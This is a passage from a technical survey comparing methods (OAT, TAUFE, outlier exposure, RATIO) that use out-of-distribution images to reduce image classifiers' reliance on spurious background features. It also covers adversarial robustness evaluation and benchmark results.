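Training on the labelled data soon gives the robust feature a positive weight, which is the case Theorem 3 covers. The attack can now shift the robust feature by λq as well, so the gradient for its weight becomes λ/2. The robust weight therefore shrinks too, but more slowly than the non-robust weights. With η = 3 and λ = 1, the gradients are 0.5 for the robust weight and 2 for each non-robust weight. With η = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.75, so the method hardly distinguishes between the features. Lee and colleagues argue that η is large in practice because networks are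 very confident on adversarial examples.

The paper includes α because of Theorem 3. Training on out-of-distribution data alone would weaken the robust feature along with the others, so the labelled data must have enough influence to restore it.

Adversarial training on labelled pictures already reduces the weight on non-robust features, but it needs many examples to do this reliably. In the theory, OOD data supply extra examples of these features without new labelled pictures.

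### What the proofs take for granted

All these results assume that the features are fixed and already separated into desirable and undesirable ones. In a real network, one unit may respond to both humps and sand, so reducing its weight would reduce the influence of both. Like the projection lemma, the theorems also don't account for how training changes the earlier layers.

The standard-training result also assumes that the classifier hardly uses the desirable feature at first. Lee and colleagues justify this by citing the known bias of image networks towards local patterns and the shortage of training data. The assumption is plausible for a network trained on 2,500 pictures, but less so for one that already classifies 94% of the test pictures correctly.

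Theorems 2 and 3 also apply only to a single moment in training. They assume the model is almost certain about every altered outside picture, which stops being true once the non-robust weights become small. They give the direction of the early steps but not where training ends.

The theoretical model assumes that the out-of-distribution data and the training data share undesirable features. The theorems depend on this assumption, and only experiments can show whether it holds.

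### How to measure robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. The result depends heavily on the attack, because a weak one makes a model look safer than it is.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the picture in many small steps to raise the model's loss. If a step takes the picture beyond the permitted limit, PGD moves it back within the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the basis of adversarial training. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses a different loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class.

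Neither is a sufficient test on its own. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two weaknesses of ordinary PGD: its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a model assigns nearly all its probability to the right class, the gradient of that loss is practically zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

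Croce and Hein's alternative, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, without gradients. When Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, 13 had robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

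### Results with adversarial training

Lee and colleagues added OOD data to two kinds of adversarial training: the PGD training of Madry and colleagues, and TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) presented in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES sums a term that rewards correct predictions on unaltered pictures and a term that penalises any difference between the predictions before and after an attack.

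The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with OOD data, as published in 2021. The OOD images came from 80 Million Tiny Images for the CIFAR datasets, and from the other 990 ImageNet classes for the ten-class ImageNet subset.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 87.48 → 86.63 | 48.29 → 49.98 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.24 → 86.76 | 52.83 → 54.63 |
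| CIFAR-100, PGD | 61.37 → 61.54 | 22.76 → 25.36 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 58.84 → 63.07 | 26.91 → 27.83 |
| ImageNet subset, PGD | 82.80 → 81.91 | 48.34 → 53.83 |

Robust accuracy rose in all five comparisons, though by less than two points on CIFAR-10. The gains under plain PGD were larger, but AutoAttack is the more trustworthy test. CutMix, which pastes patches from one training picture into another, needs no outside data. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, it reached 49.05%, within a point of OAT.

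Lee and colleagues recorded each model's best robust accuracy on the test set during the later part of training, which makes all the figures somewhat too high. This choice probably doesn't favour OAT. In similar experiments in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), Augustin, Meinke and Hein found that ordinary adversarial training peaked in robustness before the end, while training with outside data was most robust at the end. If the same happened here, picking the best result would help the ordinary model more.

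### Results with standard training

In standard training, OAT's gains were much larger with few labelled pictures than with many. With 2,500 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, OAT raised accuracy from 65.44% to 72.49%. With all 50,000, accuracy rose from 94.46% to 95.20%. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy rose from 37.90% to 42.18% with 100 labelled pictures and from 86.93% to 87.88% with all 9,894. On CIFAR-100, however, the gain was similar with 2,500 pictures (24.41% to 26.13%) and with all of them (74.87% to 76.30%). Each figure is the best test accuracy reached during training, averaged over five runs.

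Most of these results fit the explanation that OAT removes chance patterns, and so does a further experiment. Lee and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels, which left only chance patterns to learn. An ordinary network memorized all the labels, while the error of a network trained with OAT stayed high. But if the OAT network again saw only half as many labelled pictures, that may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference.

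Lee and colleagues also compared OAT, which uses pictures from outside the target classes, with adding unlabelled pictures that resemble those classes and guessing their labels. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the two methods had almost the same accuracy, 95.20% for OAT and 95.28% for the guessed labels. Combining them gave 95.53%.

Mixup, a simpler technique that trains on blends of two labelled pictures, reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.54% to 4.11% without any outside data, compared with 4.80% for OAT. Adding OAT to Mixup lowered the error slightly further, to 3.88%. For standard training on a full dataset, then, OAT is a modest addition to simpler techniques.

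### Where CIFAR-10 robustness stands in 2026

The robust accuracies from 2021 are now far below the best. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, was 73.71%. The top model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. OAT's 54.63% would rank 61st among the leaderboard's 98 robust models.

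*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench places it second because an attack adapted to its design lowers the figure to 73.10%.

Synthetic pictures have contributed a lot to this progress. All of the top ten models on RobustBench either trained on 20 to 300 million of them or build on a model that did. Real pictures resembling the target classes also helped more than OAT's outside pictures. Carmon and colleagues' model, which drew on the same 80 million images, scores 59.53% on the leaderboard, although its network and training differ from OAT's in other ways. Lee and colleagues report that adding OAT to that method made it even more robust.

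The leaderboard also suggests that OAT's gains did not come from weak comparison models. It lists the original TRADES model at 53.08%, close to the 52.83% that Lee and colleagues measured for their own version.

Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel calculates that the robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, however, OAT raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than 4 points while also improving robustness.

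### The same loss in outlier exposure

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) had already used nearly the same loss as OAT-S for a different purpose, to train classifiers to recognise inputs that belong to none of their classes. Ordinary networks are often very confident about such inputs, so Hendrycks and colleagues trained an already trained network a little further, with the uniform label on outside pictures. They credit the uniform target to a 2018 paper by Kimin Lee and colleagues, a different group from the one behind OAT. After this training, a low top probability is a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

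The method detects unfamiliar pictures well. When the detection threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, a CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly flagged 34.9% of the ordinary test pictures before outlier exposure and 9.5% after it. The rate fell even though the unfamiliar test pictures came from different datasets than the outside pictures used in training. Researchers still use outlier exposure as a baseline, for example in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

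In their image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the outside term a weight of 0.5, chosen so that accuracy hardly changed. They did not try to improve classification. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that accuracy can also fall.

A network can learn to detect outside pictures while still relying on undesirable features. It could learn some mark of the outside pictures, such as a cartoon style, and give every class the same probability whenever the mark is present. It would then satisfy the uniform label and still treat sand as evidence of a camel in every ordinary photograph. Something similar happened when Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted pictures as outliers. The network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar pictures. Lee and colleagues' proofs keep the features fixed, which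 excludes the possibility of learning such a mark.

### Attacking only the outside pictures

OAT-A also had a close predecessor, RATIO, by Augustin and colleagues. Both methods train on attacked labelled pictures with their own labels and on attacked outside pictures with the uniform label. Lee and colleagues call the two methods practically identical and say their own theory explains gains that earlier work had treated as a side effect.

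Augustin and colleagues also tested the components separately on CIFAR-10, using outside pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their attacks limit the overall size of the alteration (its ℓ2 norm), so the figures aren't comparable with those for OAT. ACET, in the third row, attacks only the outside pictures during training.

| Method | Labelled pictures in training | Outside pictures in training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
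|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Unaltered | None | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | Unaltered | Unaltered | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| ACET | Unaltered | Attacked | 94.1% | 52.3% |
| Adversarial training | Attacked | None | 90.8% | 70.4% |
| RATIO | Attacked | Attacked | 91.1% | 73.3% |

With unaltered outside pictures, the uniform label may have removed some undesirable features, but it left enough non-robust ones for the attack to succeed on every picture. Attacking the outside pictures during training raised robust accuracy to 52.3%, although the network was never trained on an attacked picture of the ten classes. The ACET network was smaller than the others, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

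Augustin and colleagues explain that training on attacked outside pictures stops spurious features from changing the network's confidence, and that this effect carries over to the labelled classes. This would be expected if the outside and labelled pictures share non-robust features, but also if the training simply made the network less sensitive to small changes in any picture. The transfer was much weaker on other data. ACET reached 28.8% on house numbers, again with outside pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. It reached only 6.2% on a version of ImageNet with broader classes, where larger alterations were allowed and the outside pictures came from the remaining ImageNet classes.

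## Can the features be suppressed before the final layer?

The uniform label lets a feature stay active on out-of-distribution images as long as it doesn't make any class more likely than the others. Park and colleagues' method, TAUFE (task-agnostic undesirable feature deactivation), instead pushes the features just before the final layer to zero on those images.

### The penalty and the training step

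Let z(x) be the list of penultimate features of picture x, and ‖z(x)‖² the sum of their squares. TAUFE minimises

average over target data of L(x, y) + λ · average over OOD data of ‖z(x_o)‖².

Here L is the ordinary task loss, and λ sets the weight of the outside data. The derivative of the penalty with respect to a feature is 2λ times the feature's value, so strong responses shrink fastest. If an empty dune produces a sand feature of 3 and a shape feature of 0.1, then with λ = 0.1 the derivatives are 0.6 for sand and 0.02 for shape, a thirty-fold difference.

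Each training step has four parts.

1. Draw a batch of labelled pictures and a batch of OOD pictures.
2. Compute the task loss on the labelled pictures and the penalty on the OOD pictures.
3. Change the layers that compute the features so that the sum of the two falls.
4. Change the final layer so that the task loss alone falls.

The penalty does not include the final layer's weights, so that layer learns nothing directly from the out-of-distribution images. OAT, by contrast, trains the final layer on those images too.

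A low penalty doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the background. If every feature halves and every weight in the final layer doubles, the predictions stay the same while the penalty falls to a quarter. Park and colleagues also use weight decay, which limits this effect by keeping weights small. A unit could also respond to sand only when there is an animal in the picture. It would be inactive on an empty dune but still push the prediction for a cow on a beach towards "camel".

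### Tasks without class probabilities

A network that draws a box around a bird outputs four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners. OAT has no target to assign to an out-of-distribution picture here, because no box represents "no answer" the way equal probabilities do. TAUFE still works unchanged, because its penalty applies to the features in the penultimate layer. When those features are zero, the final layer outputs only its bias terms, so every out-of-distribution picture gets the same box regardless of its scenery.

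### An earlier use of the penalty

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) had already used the squared length of the features to help networks reject inputs from unknown classes. Its Objectosphere loss combines the squared length with the uniform label. The loss also penalises labelled pictures whose features are shorter than a chosen minimum, which stops the network from shrinking all its features together.

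They prove that if the final layer has no constants, setting every feature to zero satisfies the uniform label exactly, though other feature values may too. Adding the penalty makes zero the only minimum. Equal scores for ten classes impose only nine equations, while ResNet-18, which Park and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, has 512 penultimate features. Without the penalty, the uniform label therefore leaves at least 503 directions in which the features can vary freely.

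In practice the uniform label may shrink the features anyway. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with letters as outside data, and tested it on characters from the Devanagari script. The average length of the features was 32.3 after ordinary training, 1.5 with the uniform label and 2.2 with the Objectosphere loss. But this network had only two penultimate features, so ten classes left hardly any room for a non-zero solution. The result is therefore weak evidence about a layer with 512 features.

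The penalty doesn't reliably shrink features to zero either. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) found that the feature lengths of background samples peaked near zero but spread over the whole range.

### Does the uniform label entangle features?

Lee and colleagues' proof for OAT assumes that desirable and undesirable features are already separate when they reach the final layer. Park and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and argue that the uniform label itself mixes the two. They start from the distance between a picture's features z and the weights w_k of class k:

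‖z − w_k‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖w_k‖² − 2 z · w_k.

If the weights of all classes have about the same length, equal scores z · w_k imply equal distances. An outside picture with the uniform label is then equally far from every class, so it lies on the decision boundary. Lee and colleagues describe the uniform label in the same way. Park and colleagues add that any undesirable features a camel picture shares with the outside pictures will pull the camel picture towards the boundary too.

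However, a feature vector of all zeros also lies on the decision boundary, at least when the final layer has no bias terms, because it gives every class a score of zero. Both methods place out-of-distribution images on the boundary, and TAUFE differs only in choosing one particular point. So the objection to OAT can only be about where on the boundary it places the images.

The supplement to the TAUFE paper makes the argument more precise. There Park and colleagues write the features of a camel picture as d_camel + u_camel, a desirable part plus an undesirable part, and those of a cow picture as d_cow + u_cow. An outside picture has only an undesirable part. OAT moves that part onto the boundary, and they assume that the undesirable part of a labelled picture moves there too:

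u_camel = m · (d_camel + d_cow)/2 + r_camel.

The midpoint of the two desirable parts lies on the boundary, m is some number, and r_camel is perpendicular to both desirable parts. The features of the camel picture become

z_camel = (1 + m/2) · d_camel + (m/2) · d_cow + r_camel.

The camel picture now contains some of the cow's desirable features, which Park and colleagues call entanglement. The cow picture changes in the same way, with its own value of m. Under TAUFE, u_camel becomes zero and only d_camel remains.

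For example, suppose d_camel = (1, 0) and d_cow = (0, 1), with m = 1 for both animals and no perpendicular part. OAT gives the features (1.5, 0.5) for the camel and (0.5, 1.5) for the cow. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, rises from 0 to 0.6. But suppose a classifier subtracts the second feature from the first and predicts "camel" when the result is positive. The result is 1 for the camel and −1 for the cow, the same as under TAUFE, so the predictions are also the same.

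The extra part cancels because the classifier favours neither class at a point on the boundary. The cancellation requires the two desirable parts to be equally long. If they aren't, their midpoint is not on this boundary and the equation for u_camel no longer describes OAT. Under Park and colleagues' assumptions, OAT therefore removes the influence of the undesirable features on the prediction as completely as TAUFE does, so the decomposition can't explain why TAUFE would be more accurate. TAUFE does have an advantage if the final layer changes later, for instance when developers reuse the features for another task, because a new final layer could give weight to whatever OAT left in the features.

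Park and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between the features of CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes. The outside data came from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and living rooms. The similarity was 0.116 after ordinary training, 0.286 with OAT and 0.095 with TAUFE. The rise under OAT is consistent with their geometric account, but it is not evidence of harm, since models trained with OAT on the same pair of datasets classified more accurately than ordinarily trained ones at every training set size they tried.

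### Can the undesirable part be separated?

The decomposition also assumes that desirable and undesirable features are additive and that outside pictures contain no desirable ones. It sets all of u_camel to zero, although the penalty can only affect the features that the camel picture shares with the outside pictures.

Adding foreground and background features is a reasonable first approximation of how some networks represent an image. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes the output of vision-language models as a foreground vector plus a background vector, but needs further terms for interactions between the two. If a network's representation of a camel on sand differs from the sum of its representations of a camel and of sand, training on empty dunes will not account for the difference.

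Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) ran a more direct test in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*. They trained ResNet-18 to recognise eight types of blood cell, then corrupted the test pictures in eleven ways, such as blurring, and recorded how the penultimate features changed. After ordinary training, 61% of this change lay in the directions that carry information about the class. These are at most 8 of the 512 directions, so they would have held less than 2% of the change if it had been spread evenly. Removing the main directions of change made the network less accurate.

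Kirti and Zylberberg then added a training penalty on variation within each class, measured only along the class directions, and the share fell from 61% to 16.3%. Removing ten directions, estimated on separate pictures, now raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 60.9% to 69.3%. The experiment dealt with blur rather than backgrounds and used no OOD data, but it suggests that TAUFE starts from features in which the desirable and undesirable parts overlap heavily. Where they overlap, pushing an OOD picture's features to zero also weakens the response to the animal, and only the loss on labelled pictures can restore it.

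*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) addresses the same difficulty in vision-language models. Projecting out the directions that encode a protected attribute can also remove information the task needs, so the method adds back a neutral average along those directions.

### Classification results

Park and colleagues compared ordinary training, OAT and TAUFE on three classification datasets, using from 500 labelled pictures up to the full training set. ImageNet-10 is ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and the other 990 classes served as outside data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

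| Dataset and outside data | Labelled pictures | Ordinary | OAT | TAUFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 500 | 38.58 | 40.73 | 42.51 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | All | 94.22 | 94.61 | 95.02 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 500 | 11.07 | 11.27 | 12.26 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | All | 73.84 | 75.15 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet-10 (64 × 64 pixels), other ImageNet classes | 500 | 38.82 | 38.95 | 42.80 |
| ImageNet-10 (64 × 64 pixels), other ImageNet classes | All | 78.30 | 79.29 | 81.09 |

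TAUFE beat OAT by 0.07 to 3.92 percentage points in all 40 comparisons, which include a second outside dataset for each task and a larger picture size for ImageNet-10. The paper's headline improvement over OAT, up to 9.88%, is the relative increase from 38.95% to 42.80% on ImageNet-10 with 500 labelled pictures, a difference of 3.85 points. With all of CIFAR-10, TAUFE beat ordinary training by 0.80 points with LSUN as the outside dataset and by 0.23 with house numbers.

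The comparison is somewhat unfair to OAT because Park and colleagues tuned λ, choosing 0.1 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.01 for ImageNet-10, but fixed OAT's weight α at 1. Lee and colleagues had themselves used an α of 0.1 or 0.2 for standard training on their full ten-class ImageNet subset, so OAT might have done better on ImageNet-10 with a lower α.

The amount of outside data probably matters more. In the tests with few labels, Park and colleagues used only as many outside pictures as labelled ones. With 2,500 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and LSUN, OAT gained 0.57 points. Lee and colleagues had reported a gain of about 7 points with the same number of labels, but they used five million outside pictures from a different source. The tests are therefore evidence that TAUFE works better when outside data are scarce, but they don't show whether it would stay ahead with plentiful data.

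Park and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.21 points for TAUFE across the classification tests. These are very small for networks that learn from a few hundred randomly chosen pictures, so all five runs may have used the same sample.

TAUFE also improved semi-supervised and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With 250 labelled pictures, adding TAUFE with LSUN as the out-of-distribution data raised accuracy from 88.32% to 90.10% for MixMatch, a method that guesses labels for unlabelled pictures of the task's own classes. In adversarial training, TAUFE raised accuracy from 44.26% to 45.48% under a PGD attack and from 71.22% to 72.31% on unaltered pictures. The gain in robustness is uncertain because Park and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, a stronger test.

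### Drawing boxes around objects

For box regression, Park and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to draw boxes around birds (the CUB200 dataset) and cars (Stanford Cars). The out-of-distribution images came from ImageNet, with its bird and vehicle classes removed, or from Places365, a collection of scenes. They measured performance by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. They tried three loss functions and three training set sizes.

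Average IoU was higher than with ordinary training in all 36 comparisons, by 0.03 to 2.57 points. The largest gain, from 86.54% to 89.11%, came on cars with 4,000 labelled pictures. With all the car pictures and the same loss, IoU rose only from 91.25% to 91.40%. The test can't include OAT, so it shows that the penalty works outside classification but doesn't show that acting on features is better than acting on scores.

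Weakly supervised localisation allows a comparison with OAT. The network trains only on class labels, such as the species of a bird, without bounding boxes. Class activation mapping then computes how much the features at each position contribute to the score of the correct class. The predicted box is the tightest one around the largest connected region of strong contributions, and it counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

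With 2,000 labelled bird pictures and ImageNet as outside data, the share of correct boxes was 54.45% after ordinary training, 55.24% with OAT and 59.68% with TAUFE. TAUFE's 4.44-point gain over OAT is the 8.03% improvement that the paper gives as its other headline figure. With all the bird pictures, the shares were 64.02%, 64.91% and 65.56%, respectively.

In Park and colleagues' tests on cars with Places365 as outside data, OAT beat TAUFE with 4,000 labelled pictures (68.58% against 67.64%) and, barely, with all of them (71.66% against 71.62%). The 4,000-picture result is an exception to their claim that TAUFE was best in every test with few labels.

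These tests are closer to the desert problem than classification is, because a map that covers the background produces a bad box. But class activation maps tend to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head. Boxes can therefore also improve when the map covers more of the bird, even if the network uses the background as much as before.

### Later methods that act on features

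*Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning* (2023), by Kim, Park and colleagues, several of whom also developed TAUFE, suppresses features without outside data. It covers networks that see each picture only once while new classes keep arriving. Kim, Park and colleagues ruled out TAUFE and OAT because such a system has little memory for extra pictures. Their method, DropTop, combines the responses of the first and last layers into a map of the picture and blanks out the positions with the strongest response. It assumes that networks respond most strongly to easy cues such as backgrounds.

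A strong response can also come from the animal, so DropTop keeps adjusting how much it blanks out, alternating between a larger and a smaller share and keeping whichever lowers the training loss more. Adding it to existing methods improved average accuracy by up to 10.4%. But the training loss may be an unreliable way to choose the share, because relying on a background that predicts the label in the training data also lowers that loss.

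*Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) leaves the features unchanged but cuts their connections to particular classes. If developers have some data without the bias, its method, EvA, picks the features whose values for a class differ most between these data and the training set. Otherwise, it picks the features that contribute most to the network's confidence. In both cases, EvA then sets these features' weights for that class to zero and retrains the remaining weights of the final layer.

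On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, EvA raised ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy from 63.74% to 81.31% without unbiased data and to 86.70% with it. Worst-group accuracy directly measures the effect on a known background, which none of Park and colleagues' tests did. This accuracy fell steeply once EvA erased more than about 50% of the features without unbiased data, or 60% with it, probably because EvA was then erasing desirable features too.

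EvA's results also raise a problem for TAUFE. In a test on recognising human actions, any two classes shared few erased features, and erasing features separately for each class gave higher accuracy than erasing the same ones for all classes. A feature that misleads the network about one class may be useful for another. TAUFE can't suppress a feature for only one class, because it shrinks the feature before the final layer assigns it to any class.

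Other recent methods adjust features individually but need more information about the bias or the labelled data. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses an auxiliary network to split CLIP's internal responses into many separate features, then zeroes the features that respond more strongly when a known spurious cue is present. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) learns a scaling factor for each feature from estimates of what the class averages would be without the bias. In its simplified model, the best factor is 0 for a spurious feature and 1 for a desirable one.

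Contrastive analysis, a related line of work, applies an idea like TAUFE's to only part of the representation. In *Separating common from salient patterns with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024), the network computes two sets of features. One set must take the same fixed, uninformative value on every outside picture, much as TAUFE requires zeros. The other set describes what the two datasets have in common, and a further constraint keeps the two sets independent. The network keeps the shared features separate instead of discarding them, so they can be inspected. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (He, Lesné and colleagues, 2025) extends this separation to image generators and applies it to faces, animals and medical scans.

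## What exactly must the two datasets share, and not share?

The shared-features assumption is that the two datasets have undesirable features in common but not desirable ones. This concerns only the pictures, but whether a network stops using an undesirable feature also depends on how the network computes its features. The full assumption therefore has four conditions, two about the data and two about the model.

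### Four conditions

1. The undesirable features occur in the OOD data and vary there. With both OAT and TAUFE, the correction from an outside picture is proportional to the feature's value on that picture. If the sand feature is zero on every outside picture, training on those pictures leaves it alone.
2. The desirable features are absent from the OOD data, or nearly constant there. Training corrects every active feature in the same way, so an animal shape that occurs in the outside pictures loses influence along with the background.
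3. The model represents desirable and undesirable features separately. Otherwise, training cannot reduce the influence of one without reducing that of the other.
4. The model computes an undesirable feature in the same way on both datasets. Training lowers the influence of sand on empty dunes, which helps only if the same sand feature affects the prediction for a camel on a dune.

Lee and colleagues make a stronger assumption in their theoretical model, that the undesirable feature has exactly the same distribution in both datasets. A looser match also works, but more slowly. For small scores, the penalty on a weight grows with the variance of its feature in the outside data, so pictures that show sand at half the usual strength produce about a quarter of the penalty.

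### Other outside pictures in the two-feature example

The conditions on the data are easy to check in the linear example with two features. The labelled pictures are a camel on sand at (1, 2) and a cow on grass at (−1, −2), where the first number is the shape and the second is the background. The test case is a camel on grass at (1, −2), which should get a positive score. The table shows the result of requiring different outside pictures to score exactly zero.

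| Outside pictures | Points | Weights (shape, background) | Camel on grass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 | Relies mainly on the background |
| Empty dune, empty meadow | (0, 2), (0, −2) | (1, 0) | +1 | Removes the background |
| Blank wall | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 | Changes nothing |
| Llama in a desert, goat on grass | (1, 2), (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 | Leaves no direction that separates the classes |
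| Llama and goat by a blank wall | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | −1 | Removes the shape and keeps the background |
| Llama in a desert, llama on grass | (1, 2), (1, −2) | (0.5, 0) | 0 | Removes the background, but every camel scores 0 |

The blank wall belongs to neither class, so it counts as OOD data, but it contains nothing for training to remove. The ordinary classifier already gives it a score of zero.

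The llama in the desert has the same two feature values as the camel, and the goat has the same values as the cow. Requiring the classifier to output zero on the outside pictures therefore requires it to output zero on the labelled ones too. A softer penalty does not help, because it either leaves the ordinary classifier unchanged or shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the background keeps twice the weight of the shape.

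If the out-of-distribution pictures show the llama and the goat by a blank wall, they differ only in shape. Training then removes shape, and the model can use only the background to tell the animals apart, which is the opposite of what the method's users want.

The pair of llamas shows that a desirable feature can do harm even if it is constant in the outside data. To avoid this, its value there must also lie about midway between its values for the classes. In this example it equals the camel's value, so the decision boundary passes through the camels.

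Partial resemblance between the animals can reverse the effect of the background. Suppose the llama and the goat have only half the shape values of the camel and the cow, so that their points are (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, −2). The weights become (2, −0.5), so sand now counts as evidence against a camel. The classifier correctly labels a camel on grass, but it would mistake a camel in the desert for a cow if the animal's shape were faint enough.

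An undesirable feature does not have to vary. In this example, the empty dune alone would give the weights (1, 0) because its background value is far from the midpoint between the classes. Variation is still safer because a model can partly offset a constant value by changing its constant term b.

### Outside pictures with and without the background

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, classify OOD inputs by which features they share with the training data. Invariant features are essential for recognising the class, like the shape of a bird's beak. Environmental features are only correlated with the class, like the water behind a waterbird. These correspond to desirable and spurious features, respectively.

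A spurious OOD input contains environmental features from the training data but no invariant ones. An example is a boat on water when the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. A non-spurious OOD input, such as a cat indoors, contains neither. In the table above, the empty dune is a spurious OOD input and the blank wall is a non-spurious one. The llama fits neither description because it has the camel's shape. Ming and colleagues exclude such cases from their main theorem by assuming that the outside object contributes nothing along the direction that separates the classes.

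They studied detection, where a system has to notice at test time that a picture belongs to none of its classes. They trained networks on Waterbirds, with 70% of the birds on their usual background of land or water. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary bird pictures, the detector also accepted 74% of landscapes without birds, compared with an average of 37% for three collections of non-spurious OOD pictures. The networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

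Newer detectors still often fail on such pictures. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on five benchmarks. On Waterbirds, the best method accepted only 4.7% of the spurious OOD pictures, but in a test on hair colour, where the OOD pictures showed bald men, every method accepted more than 93%. In another test, the classes were city cars and country cars, and the OOD pictures showed typical surroundings without a car. When a random picture with a car was paired with a random picture without one, a standard network was more confident about the picture without a car in about 61% of pairs.

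This confidence is a problem for detection, but removing the background requires it. Developers already know that their training pictures of empty landscapes belong to no class, so they do not have to detect them. If the network assigns 99% probability to "waterbird" for a water scene, training with the uniform label produces a large correction to the features that caused the mistake.

Ming and colleagues' theory also shows why the uniform label is the right target for these pictures. A classifier that used only invariant features would place spurious OOD inputs on its decision boundary and give each of two equally common classes a probability of 0.5. Its predictions would therefore already match the uniform label.

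Whether an OOD dataset is spurious depends on the task. Ming and colleagues' non-spurious datasets included house numbers and LSUN scenes, and Park and colleagues used the same two sources as outside data for CIFAR. Neither would be a natural choice for reducing a bird classifier's reliance on water, but pictures of living rooms could share backgrounds with CIFAR's cats and dogs.

What the network responds to also matters, and this may differ from what a person sees. When Ming and colleagues raised the share of birds on their usual background from 50% to 90%, the detector accepted more house numbers too (44% instead of 15%), although the results varied widely between runs. House numbers contain no lakes or forests, so one possible explanation is that the network's "water" feature partly responds to colours or textures that also occur in them.

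Real OOD pictures that show a spurious feature without the class exist for many classes. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, identified 322 spurious features in 233 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for such pictures. Four networks classified pictures of bird feeders as "hummingbird" and pictures of graffiti as "freight car". Neuhaus and colleagues kept only pictures that triggered the wrong class, so their results do not show how common these pictures are.

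Developers can also make such pictures from the training data. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) corrupts the features that belong to the task, such as the shape of a cow's head, and keeps the rest, such as the grass. It uses the altered data to find and correct for correlations between the background and the label, rather than to train with a uniform label.

### Separate directions

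Shape and background can be represented separately even if each unit mixes them. Suppose one unit computes shape plus background and a second computes shape minus background. The empty dune then gives the values (2, −2) and the empty meadow gives (−2, 2). The classifier can score both as zero only if it gives the two units equal weights. The background then cancels when the units are added, so the classifier again uses only the shape.

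If the network had only the first unit, the dune would force that unit's weight to zero, and the classifier would lose the shape as well. So shape and background need different directions in feature space, but they can share units. This weakens Park and colleagues' objection to the proof for OAT, because with a linear final layer the method can work without perfectly disentangled features.

The angle between the shape and background directions determines how much of the shape remains after the background is removed. Removal leaves the shape intact if the directions are perpendicular, but halves its length if they are 30 degrees apart. The classifier can compensate by doubling the weight on what remains, but this also doubles the effect of any noise there.

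Real networks do mix features within units. Neuhaus and colleagues discuss an earlier study of a network with 1,000 classes and 2,048 units in its penultimate layer. People who inspected the units labelled some as essential for one class and spurious for another, even though the pictures looked quite different.

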